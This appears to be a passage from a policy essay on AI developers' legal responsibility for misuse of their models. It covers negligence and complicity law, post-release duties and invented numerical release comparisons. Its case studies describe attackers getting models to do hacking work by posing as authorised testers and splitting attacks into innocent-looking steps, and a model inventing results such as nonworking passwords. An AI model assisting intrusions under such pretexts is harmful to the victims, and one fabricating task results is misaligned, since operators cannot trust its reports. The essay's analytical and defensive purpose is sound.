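An honest assessment helps most where liability depends on whether the developer behaved reasonably. Reasonableness is central to negligence, and it is also a defence to assisting crime under Britain's Serious Crime Act. The developer can use the assessment to show that it looked for the danger as a careful company would, acted on what it found and could not have known the rest. If a new method of attack later makes the model far more dangerous than the tests suggested, the assessment is still good evidence of care, because a court should judge it by what people knew at the time. An assessment helps less where liability does not depend on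 fault, and not at all where a law forbids the supply outright. Under a purpose standard, the developer of an ordinary model rarely needs one.

The second half of the claim is most accurate about general knowledge. Suppose testers report that a model, once retrained, can guide an amateur through the hardest steps of making a nerve agent, and the chief executive reads the report and publishes the weights a week later. She cannot then deny knowing what the model could do. But this is only general knowledge, so the report could be very damaging in a negligence case without proving complicity. The report matters a great deal for moral blame, because she had a specific warning about mass casualties and could easily have prevented her model from contributing to them.

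Whether she ignored the warning or overruled it also matters. She might have asked a second team to repeat the test, learned that the first had made an error and written down why she accepted the new result. An executive can disagree with her testers in good faith, and a rule that treated every internal warning as decisive would let the most worried employee block any release. The British ministers in Al-Haq were in the same position. They openly accepted that there was a clear risk and gave reasons for continuing. Their own assessment proves that they knew of the risk, so any defence of the exemption depends on whether those reasons were good enough. A reviewer should ask whether an executive's reasons for overruling her testers address the danger the testers found, and whether she wrote those reasons down before the release or only after something went wrong.

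The main practical worry is that companies will write less if a frank report can be used against them. Their lawyers may advise testers to avoid words such as "dangerous", or may commission the tests themselves so that the company can claim the results as confidential legal advice. American law protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, and courts have mostly declined to create a special privilege for a company's candid criticism of itself. A developer therefore can't count on keeping bad results secret, though it can make them harder to find.

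Laws that require an assessment reduce the incentive to avoid one, because a missing report is then itself a violation. They do less to prevent vague reports, since a developer can comply with a disclosure law in very cautious language. A reviewer can counter this by treating vagueness as a failure of the last check. If a developer reports that a model "may present some risks in certain domains" without naming the tests it failed, the reviewer should give the developer no credit for the report and ask to see the testers' original results.

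## Responding when misuse appears after release

Courts judge a supplier's help by what the supplier knew when it gave that help, so a developer can't become an accomplice to a crime by learning about it after it is over. But misuse often goes on for weeks, and an API operator may keep supplying the model throughout. If the operator learns on Monday that a customer is breaking into a bank's computers, every request it answers for that customer on Tuesday is new help, given with far more knowledge than before. Continued supply counted against Frans van Anraat in the same way, because he kept supplying Iraq after a gas attack had killed thousands.

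### What a supplier can still do

An API operator can suspend a customer within minutes, so continuing to serve that customer after a specific warning is a choice, even if it happens only because nobody read the warning. A specific warning identifies an account and a crime, and includes some reason to believe the accusation. A general warning that criminals favor the model is a reason to screen users of sensitive functions more carefully, but it doesn't identify which customers to suspend.

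A developer that has released a model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded, but it can stop hosting the files. If it keeps hosting them, it supplies the model to each new downloader, but it cannot identify these people, and they could usually get the same files elsewhere. Leaving the files up therefore adds little to its responsibility unless its page is still the main source. Technical support matters more, because the developer gives it to a particular user and can refuse. The developer can also tell defenders how criminals are using the model. Complicity law rarely punishes silence, but a developer deserves some blame if it could easily have prevented an attack by warning someone and did not.

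The developer's most important remaining choice is about the next model. Publishing a successor is a new release, made by a developer that knows how people misused the last one. If it learns in November that extortionists favour its model and publishes a stronger one in January with the same safeguards, it cannot treat further extortion as a surprise.

Removing files after release may achieve little, as the hacking program ARTEX shows. ARTEX directs AI models to break into computers but includes no model of its own, so its developer published code rather than weights. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, for authorised security testing, and made it unavailable there on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained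 available, and in early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

The security company CrowdStrike detected attacks from one of them beginning on 17 October, nine days after the removal. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group behind the attacks targeted more than 200 organisations and broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. The removal may have discouraged some casual users, but it came about ten weeks too late to stop determined ones.

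### Anthropic and the GTG-1002 hackers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful.

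The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output.

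Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers, and in November it published a report on the operation.

Before Anthropic detected the campaign, its computers had processed every request, but nothing in its report suggests that any employee understood what the requests were for. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the hackers went unnoticed. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic seems to have promptly stopped serving each of the hackers' accounts, although the only evidence for this is its own report.

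An operator that leaves a hacker's account open to learn more is knowingly helping with break-ins. Banning the account at once would warn the hackers and end the chance to watch them, but the operator could justify waiting only briefly, preferably at the request of the police, and only if it could make the model's help useless. Delay also allows many more operations. Anthropic recorded several per second at the peak of these attacks, and at just two per second, an account left open for a day would carry out another 172,800.

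Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, describes attacks between May and August 2026 on targets that included health care organisations in Argentina. The hackers often got past the models' safeguards by claiming to be authorised testers. Anthropic had known about this trick for months by then, so one could reasonably expect better defences against it, but that doesn't mean Anthropic knew about these four groups.

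### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Human Rights Watch (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which handles intelligence. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

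Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told employees the result on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explained that the company had not looked at the defence ministry's stored data because it had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and emails, and found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

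This took 50 days from the first report, five times as long as Anthropic's investigation. Microsoft had less evidence because it refused to read what the customer had stored, and Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company could not get. Protecting privacy was a much better reason for not looking than wanting to avoid knowing. But from 6 August Microsoft had a detailed accusation about a named customer, and each further week of service needed a stronger justification. It could have paused the specific services at issue while the lawyers worked.

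The delay also made the withdrawal less effective. According to a *Guardian* report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The withdrawal ended Microsoft's own contribution through those services, even if it did not stop the surveillance. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups thought the withdrawal was too narrow and asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by Israeli authorities.

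### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen such attacks increase in several sectors since September. Attackers were using programs designed for security testing, especially ARTEX.

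Whitehouse (2026), the NCSC's technology chief, quotes the central passage of the agency's statement in his newsletter, *CTO at NCSC Summary*. The agency said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. It said the change was in speed, persistence and cost, and attributed this to the tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It added that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

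The evidence changed quickly. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts saw far more software flaws being found but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. By December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) was reporting campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). A developer that had reviewed its model in October and found no unusual misuse would therefore have needed to look again by December.

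The NCSC's statements suggest that AI mainly increases the number of attacks rather than enabling attacks that were previously impossible. A comparison of success rates alone would not show this increase.

### Which models the attackers used

Martin's account of the NCSC's warning names six attack programs but no AI models. The agency mentions open models and resold access together and does not say how many attacks involved either. Resold access is generally to closed models, so the warning is no basis for blaming open weights alone.

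According to the FBI, ARTEX can work with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as well as DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies that investigators analysed, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to the models being capable and fairly cheap, and showing no visible resistance when attackers described the work as penetration testing. The four groups in CrowdStrike's study, by contrast, mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models.

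Both findings depend on which attackers investigators could observe. All four groups in CrowdStrike's study had left their servers open, and more careful attackers may prefer other models. Anthropic can report misuse of Claude because it monitors Claude, but nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer in the same way. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers for that reason. A company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds can therefore appear to have a more dangerous product than a company that doesn't.

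Knowing that an attacker used DeepSeek also doesn't show how they got access to it. They might have downloaded the weights, rented the model from a hosting company or used DeepSeek's own API. In the last two cases, the hosting company or DeepSeek could have suspended the account. Resale makes tracing even harder. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that hide who is using American models. The advisory is about copying models' abilities, but a proxy could hide a hacker just as well.

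The autumn's evidence shows that attackers used both open and closed models, and that DeepSeek's were popular with one set of ARTEX users. It does not show how many attacks would have failed without a particular model, or that any developer knew of a particular attack in time to stop it. But the developers it names have a reason to check how attackers are using their models.

### A procedure for reassessment

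In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the trade minister to reassess the licence for F-35 parts within six weeks. A developer can't count on a court to set such a deadline, so it should decide before release what will make it reconsider. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to a model's training, tools or release method. For published weights, they suggest watching indirect signals, such as modified versions on public sites and abuse of similar closed models. They set no deadlines, so the ones below are proposals.

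| Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that an account is taking part in a serious attack | The safety employee on duty | One hour | Suspend the account and keep its records |
| Detailed outside report about a named customer | Head of safety, with legal advice | Three days | Pause the services in question, or record why not |
| Evidence that many criminals use a published model | The committee that approved the release | Two weeks | Retest the model, and warn hosting sites and defenders |
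| A planned successor or a new form of release | The same committee | Before release | Examine past misuse and test the new version |

The first deadline is short because, according to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. An employee who must first get a vice-president's approval will often act too late. A suspension can be reversed, so it needs less proof than accusing the customer to the police. If the customer runs an ambulance service, the operator should block the dangerous functions and leave the rest working. Sales staff should have no vote on suspensions, and customers should have a quick way to appeal.

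The operator should notify victims first, because they can still change passwords and close the route the attackers used. The message should name the affected systems and the times of the attack, and the operator can send it before knowing who was responsible. The operator should also notify the authorities. OpenAI faces lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting after closing an account without telling the police. A publisher of weights usually cannot identify victims, but it can warn the makers of vulnerable software and the sites that host modified versions of the model.

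There are some legal deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice promise to send a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it was involved in a death. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but its definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most fraud and hacking.

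Other developers also need to know about the misuse, since a banned hacker can switch to another model. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic published in September with samples of malicious code and prompts, so that competitors could look for the same abuse. In one case, Anthropic's systems had blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity.

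### Does responsibility follow control?

Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that ARTEX's developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with the program. Many developers of open models would similarly argue that they cannot be responsible for what they no longer control.

The founder of the web-publishing software Drupal makes a more careful version of the argument in *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es. He would hold model developers responsible for training, testing and release, product builders for what their products may do, and users for deliberate misuse. Several may share responsibility for one incident, because each had a different chance to prevent it. He would block a release only if it made mass casualties or comparable harm much easier to cause and if blocking it would substantially reduce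 the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition.

This division of duties is sensible. It would be unfair to expect a developer to suspend someone who runs the model on a computer the developer can't access. A company that rents out an open model can suspend its customers, so it takes on an API operator's duties, regardless of who trained the model.

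But the principle cannot mean that responsibility ends when control does, because a developer could then escape responsibility by publishing the model's weights. The essay's example is a bar, which in many US states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. An API operator is in roughly the same position, since it can watch its customers and stop serving them. A developer that publishes weights is more like someone who leaves crates of whisky in the street, because it can't stop people from misusing the model only because it chose to give up that control.

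The essay largely accepts this, since it treats release as the developer's own decision and acknowledges that nobody can effectively reverse it. If a model is dangerous enough, release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over it. The developer should therefore be held responsible at release for the foreseeable results of giving up control, and afterwards for how it uses any control it still has.

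## A worked assessment of three releases

The three releases below and all their numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 attackers a year each try once to break into a company's computers. With existing tools, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. An equally capable model will be openly available in six months, so the assessor counts only the 500 attempts before then. If nobody releases anything, ten of those attempts succeed.

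In Release A, a developer publishes the weights of a modest model that raises attackers' success rate to 2.1%. In Release B, an operator offers a much stronger model through an API. Its controls stop 90% of attackers, who go back to their existing tools. The other 10% use the model and succeed 5% of the time. In Release C, the developer publishes the weights of the model from Release B, and every attacker uses it.

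| Over six months | A: modest open model | B: strong model behind an API | C: B's model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the model | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Success rate with it | 2.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Successes assisted | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Successes in the same attempts without it | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Successes added | 0.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Added cost | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $15 million |

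A assists about four times as many successful attacks as B, but only a third as many that would have failed without the model's help. About 5% of the successful attacks that A assists would have failed without it (0.5 ÷ 10.5), compared with 60% for B and C. A plaintiff would therefore find it easier to argue that the help was substantial in an attack assisted by B than in one assisted by A.

Nobody could detect A's effect in crime statistics, because the number of successes would often vary by three in either direction by chance. C's 15 extra successes would be obvious.

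B and C use the same model, so only the operator's controls account for the difference between them. If the controls stopped only half of malicious users, B would add 7.5 successes. The controls would have to stop nearly 97% for B to add as little as A.

OpenAI's gpt-oss resembled A when it came out in 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other open models did about as well. But the best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a release can add little even when the capabilities already available are worrying.

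### Defenders and a rare disaster

Suppose defenders use C to find and fix flaws, and this cuts attackers' success rate by 20%, from 5% to 4%. C then assists 20 successful attacks, and the total is 10 higher than it would have been without C. Defenders would have to cut the success rate by 60% to cancel that increase.

Defenders can also use B. If they achieve the same cut of a fifth through the API, the 450 attackers the operator blocked succeed 7.2 times and the other 50 succeed twice, for a total of 9.2 successes, compared with ten if there were no release. B breaks even if defenders cut the success rate by about 13%, and A breaks even at about 5%. The API's filters will block some legitimate security work, but B still prevents more attacks than it adds if defenders get two-thirds of the protection that the weights would have given them.

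Suppose C also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, such as an attack that disables a country's payment system for weeks. This adds $100 million in expected losses, nearly seven times the cost of C's other attacks and far more than the $5 million that defenders save. But the probability of the disaster is the number with the least evidence behind it. If it were about 1 in 6,700, the disaster would add only as much expected loss as the ordinary attacks, and no existing test can distinguish that probability from 1 in 1,000.

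B has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its controls stop 90% of the people who might cause the disaster, the remaining chance is 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of $10 million. That is far more than B's ordinary attacks cost. People capable of causing such a disaster are also probably better than most at getting past the controls. The operator should therefore reserve the most dangerous functions for vetted users.

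### The assessment records

Commey recommends that a release memorandum state the period it covers, the groups affected, each group's chance of getting such a model with and without the release, the evidence for the estimates and what would reopen the decision. An assessor who wants to apply a probability threshold also has to define the harm first. If the harm is at least one extra successful attack, its probability is 39% for A, 78% for B and almost 100% for C. In the earlier militia example, a 40% chance that prisoners would be murdered counted as a clear risk, so under this definition even A would probably count as one.

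But one extra theft of a company's files is much less serious than a murder, so before testing, the assessor defines "serious harm" as ten or more extra successful attacks in six months. The chance of reaching that threshold is about 93% for C and less than 1 in 100,000 for A and B.

In the records, we assume that each developer tested a version without safeguards, did not encourage crime and received no warning about a particular user. For the legal verdicts, we also assume that somebody has since committed a crime with the model's help. "Risk tests" means laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act, under which believing that misuse is likely can be enough.

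| Entry | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Some users will commit crimes; none identified | The same, until monitoring flags an account | The same as A, and tests show strong hacking ability |
| Contribution | 10.5 assisted, 0.5 added | 2.5 assisted, 1.5 added | 25 assisted, 15 added; possible disaster |
| Mitigation | None that lasts | Controls stop 90%; vetting for the most dangerous functions | None that lasts; defenders prevent 5 |
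| Overriding if harm outweighs benefit | Approve if defenders cut success by 5% | Approve if vetting makes the disaster negligible | Refuse |
| Overriding if substantial or clear | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Overriding if more likely than not | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Overriding if mitigation cannot substantially reduce it | Approve, as the risk is small to begin with | Approve | Refuse |
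| Purpose test | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge test | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Risk tests | Weak case | Weak case if the controls are reasonable | Arguable |
| Decision | Publish | Offer | Do not publish; offer through an API, as in B |
| Reopen if | Somebody retrains it to do much better | Testers get past the controls more than 10% of the time | An equal model becomes public, or defenders are ready |

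Taken literally, the fourth reading of "overriding", proposed by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, would block A as well, because nobody can mitigate the risk from a published model. But the clinic was concerned with serious human rights violations, so it is reasonable to apply its reading only to risks that are serious before mitigation.

### Where the verdicts disagree

Every reading of "overriding" blocks C, yet the purpose test clears its developer and the knowledge test probably does too. These results are compatible. Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* (2026) warns against confusing the proof needed to hold someone responsible with the level of risk that should stop a transfer. It compares the threshold for the treaty's ban on arms for atrocities to the suspicion that justifies opening a criminal investigation, which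 is much less than a court needs to convict. It also places knowing that arms "would" be used for a crime between knowing that they "could" be and knowing that they "will" be.

The readings agree mainly because of how the assessor defined serious harm. If one extra attack counted as serious harm, A would pass a more-likely-than-not test, with a 39% chance of an extra attack, and B would fail, with a 78% chance, although B may prevent more attacks than it adds. A would fail too if an equivalent model were twelve months away instead of six, since its chance of an extra attack would rise to 63%.

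The two approaches also treat the disaster differently. A 1 in 1,000 chance is not "more likely than not", so the disaster wouldn't count under Switzerland's and Liechtenstein's test. It would still count under Control Arms' matrix because its impact is so serious. If the disaster were C's only danger, the two approaches would lead to opposite decisions.

C's developer might offer a compromise, giving the model to selected defenders for three months before publishing it. Commey has a formula for the chance that a typical defender has protection working before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

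**Chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. With Commey's illustrative rates of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year, the chance is about 9% for a two-week delay and 42% for a three-month delay.

A three-month delay also halves the time between C's release and the appearance of an equal model. C would then add 7.5 successes, or 5 if defenders cut the success rate by a fifth. If defenders don't reduce the success rate, the chance of ten or more extra successes falls from 93% to about 22%. C would now pass the more-likely-than-not test, though a government that refuses any clear risk might still reject it. The delayed release would add at least three times as many attacks as B.

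### Changing one fact at a time

The Arms Trade Treaty encourages governments to reassess an arms export licence when they learn something new, though Casey-Maslen and colleagues point out that it doesn't oblige them to. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair’s Report to CSP12* (2026) records that several delegations discussed suspending or revoking licences when circumstances change. A developer can't suspend or revoke access to weights it has published, so it should work out before release which facts would change its decision.

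| Changed fact | Purpose test | Knowledge test | Risk tests | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped testing | No change | No change, unless it deliberately avoided the result | Belief is harder to prove; "should have known" is easier | A and C wait for tests; B can start with a few vetted users |
| It advertised criminal uses | All three probably liable | All three probably liable | All three probably liable | Refuse all three |
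| It ignored a specific warning | No change for ordinary service | B probably liable; A and C only if the warning came before release | The same as under the knowledge test | B can continue, but without that customer |
| An equal model was already public | No change | No change | Little change | C may go ahead |

Skipping testing doesn't change how dangerous a model is, but it leaves the assessor less sure of the danger. An untested model that looks like A might turn out to be C. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected number of added successes is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.95, nearly four times the 0.5 expected from a tested A.

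A developer that cancelled a test because it feared the result may count as wilfully blind. One that didn't bother to test may be better off under the British offences, because they depend on what it actually believed. It would be worse off under the Hawley-Murphy proposal, which considers what it ought to have known.

Advertising criminal uses would change the legal verdict on A the most, even though A's model adds the least to what criminals can already do. If A's developer published a guide to extorting hospitals with the model, the guide would be good evidence of purpose, and the model's help would not have to be decisive for the release to count as assistance.

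Marketing that merely appeals to criminals may not be enough. According to FindLaw's summary of *Smith & Wesson*, neither design and marketing choices that appealed to cartels nor a failure to impose controls on dealers made the gun manufacturers accomplices. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports the Court's objection that Mexico was blaming a whole industry for practices that legislatures had chosen not to prohibit. A slogan such as "no restrictions" would probably also fall short of inducement as *Cox* defines it, but a guide to committing the wrong would qualify.

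Advertising can also increase the harm. If it raises the number of attempts in six months from 500 to 750, A assists 15.75 successes, compared with the ten that would have occurred if nobody had released it. The release therefore adds 5.75 successes instead of 0.5, even though the model hasn't improved.

Police send B's operator evidence that a named customer is preparing to break into a hospital, and the operator does nothing. Each further answer to that customer could be knowing assistance, because the operator now knows who he is and what he plans. That is true even though the answers add only 0.03 expected attacks, by raising one attacker's chance of success from 2% to 5%.

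In an analysis of *Taamneh*, Tomaszewski notes that US courts have often let knowledge and assistance compensate for each other, so that less help requires more knowledge. The warned operator fits this rule because it gives less help but knows more. C's developer gives attackers far more help in total but knows nothing about any of them, and the rule probably doesn't stretch that far. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold Cox liable after more than 160,000 notices, which suggests that a warning would not satisfy a purpose test.

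For A and C, a warning matters most if it comes before publication. If police had told C's developer beforehand that a named gang was waiting for the weights so it could use them to attack a hospital, the developer's position would have been much closer to Frans van Anraat's.

If attackers can already download a model that, like C, gives them a 5% success rate, releasing C doesn't raise that rate or add a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. It gives defenders nothing new either. This changes the release decision but not the legal verdicts, because C still assists the attackers who choose it.

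"Equal" has to mean equally useful to attackers after retraining. If the public model gives them a success rate of 4.5%, C still adds 2.5 successes over six months. The compounding problem also remains, because attackers now succeed 15 more times than they would have with the tools that existed before either model. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether such trends have changed the right threshold for release.

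### The least certain inputs

After the disaster, the assessor knows least about how many attackers there are and how much damage each successful attack does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This may be partly because the number of attackers, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. Some experts also gave narrow ranges even when their estimates were far from everyone else's.

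The defenders' effect is similarly uncertain, and the same study did not model defenders' reactions. Estimates of the time until an equal model appears are better but still vary. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is for hacking, while Casper and colleagues cite research that put open models six to twelve months behind in general. In the example, C adds 10 successes if the gap is four months and 30 if it is twelve.

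A single figure of $15 million shows none of this. The assessor could instead give each input a range that is 90% likely to contain the true value.

| Input for Release C | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 333 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Months until an equal model is public | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Percentage points added to the success rate | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Cost per success | $200,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

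Multiplying all the low values gives $250,000, and multiplying all the high ones gives $900 million. Neither is a sensible estimate, because it is unlikely that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each input is as likely to be double the central value as half of it, the combined range is narrower. The inputs are uncertain by factors of 3, 2, 2 and 5, so the result is uncertain by a factor of

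***e*^√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 9**

The 90% range for C's ordinary attacks is then about $1.7 million to $133 million. The average is $36 million, more than twice the central estimate, because the high outcomes are much further from that estimate than the low ones. The human experts' estimates in the ransomware study were skewed in the same way, with an average above the 75th percentile.

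That study suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. For C, the ordinary attacks have about a 62% chance of costing more than $10 million and about an 8% chance of costing more than $100 million. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is about 0.2%, and more than half of that comes from the disaster. The assessor should report the disaster separately, so that a reader who disagrees with the 1-in-1,000 estimate can substitute another.

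Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open weights than for an API, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. B's operator can keep testing its controls and tighten them if they stop fewer than 90% of malicious users.

Comparing releases B and C is easier than estimating the harm from either. The number of attackers, the time until an equally capable model appears, the success rates and the cost per success affect both equally, so errors in them cancel out. Leaving defenders aside, C adds ten times as much harm as B as long as B's controls stop 90% of attackers, whether C's total harm is $2 million or $100 million.
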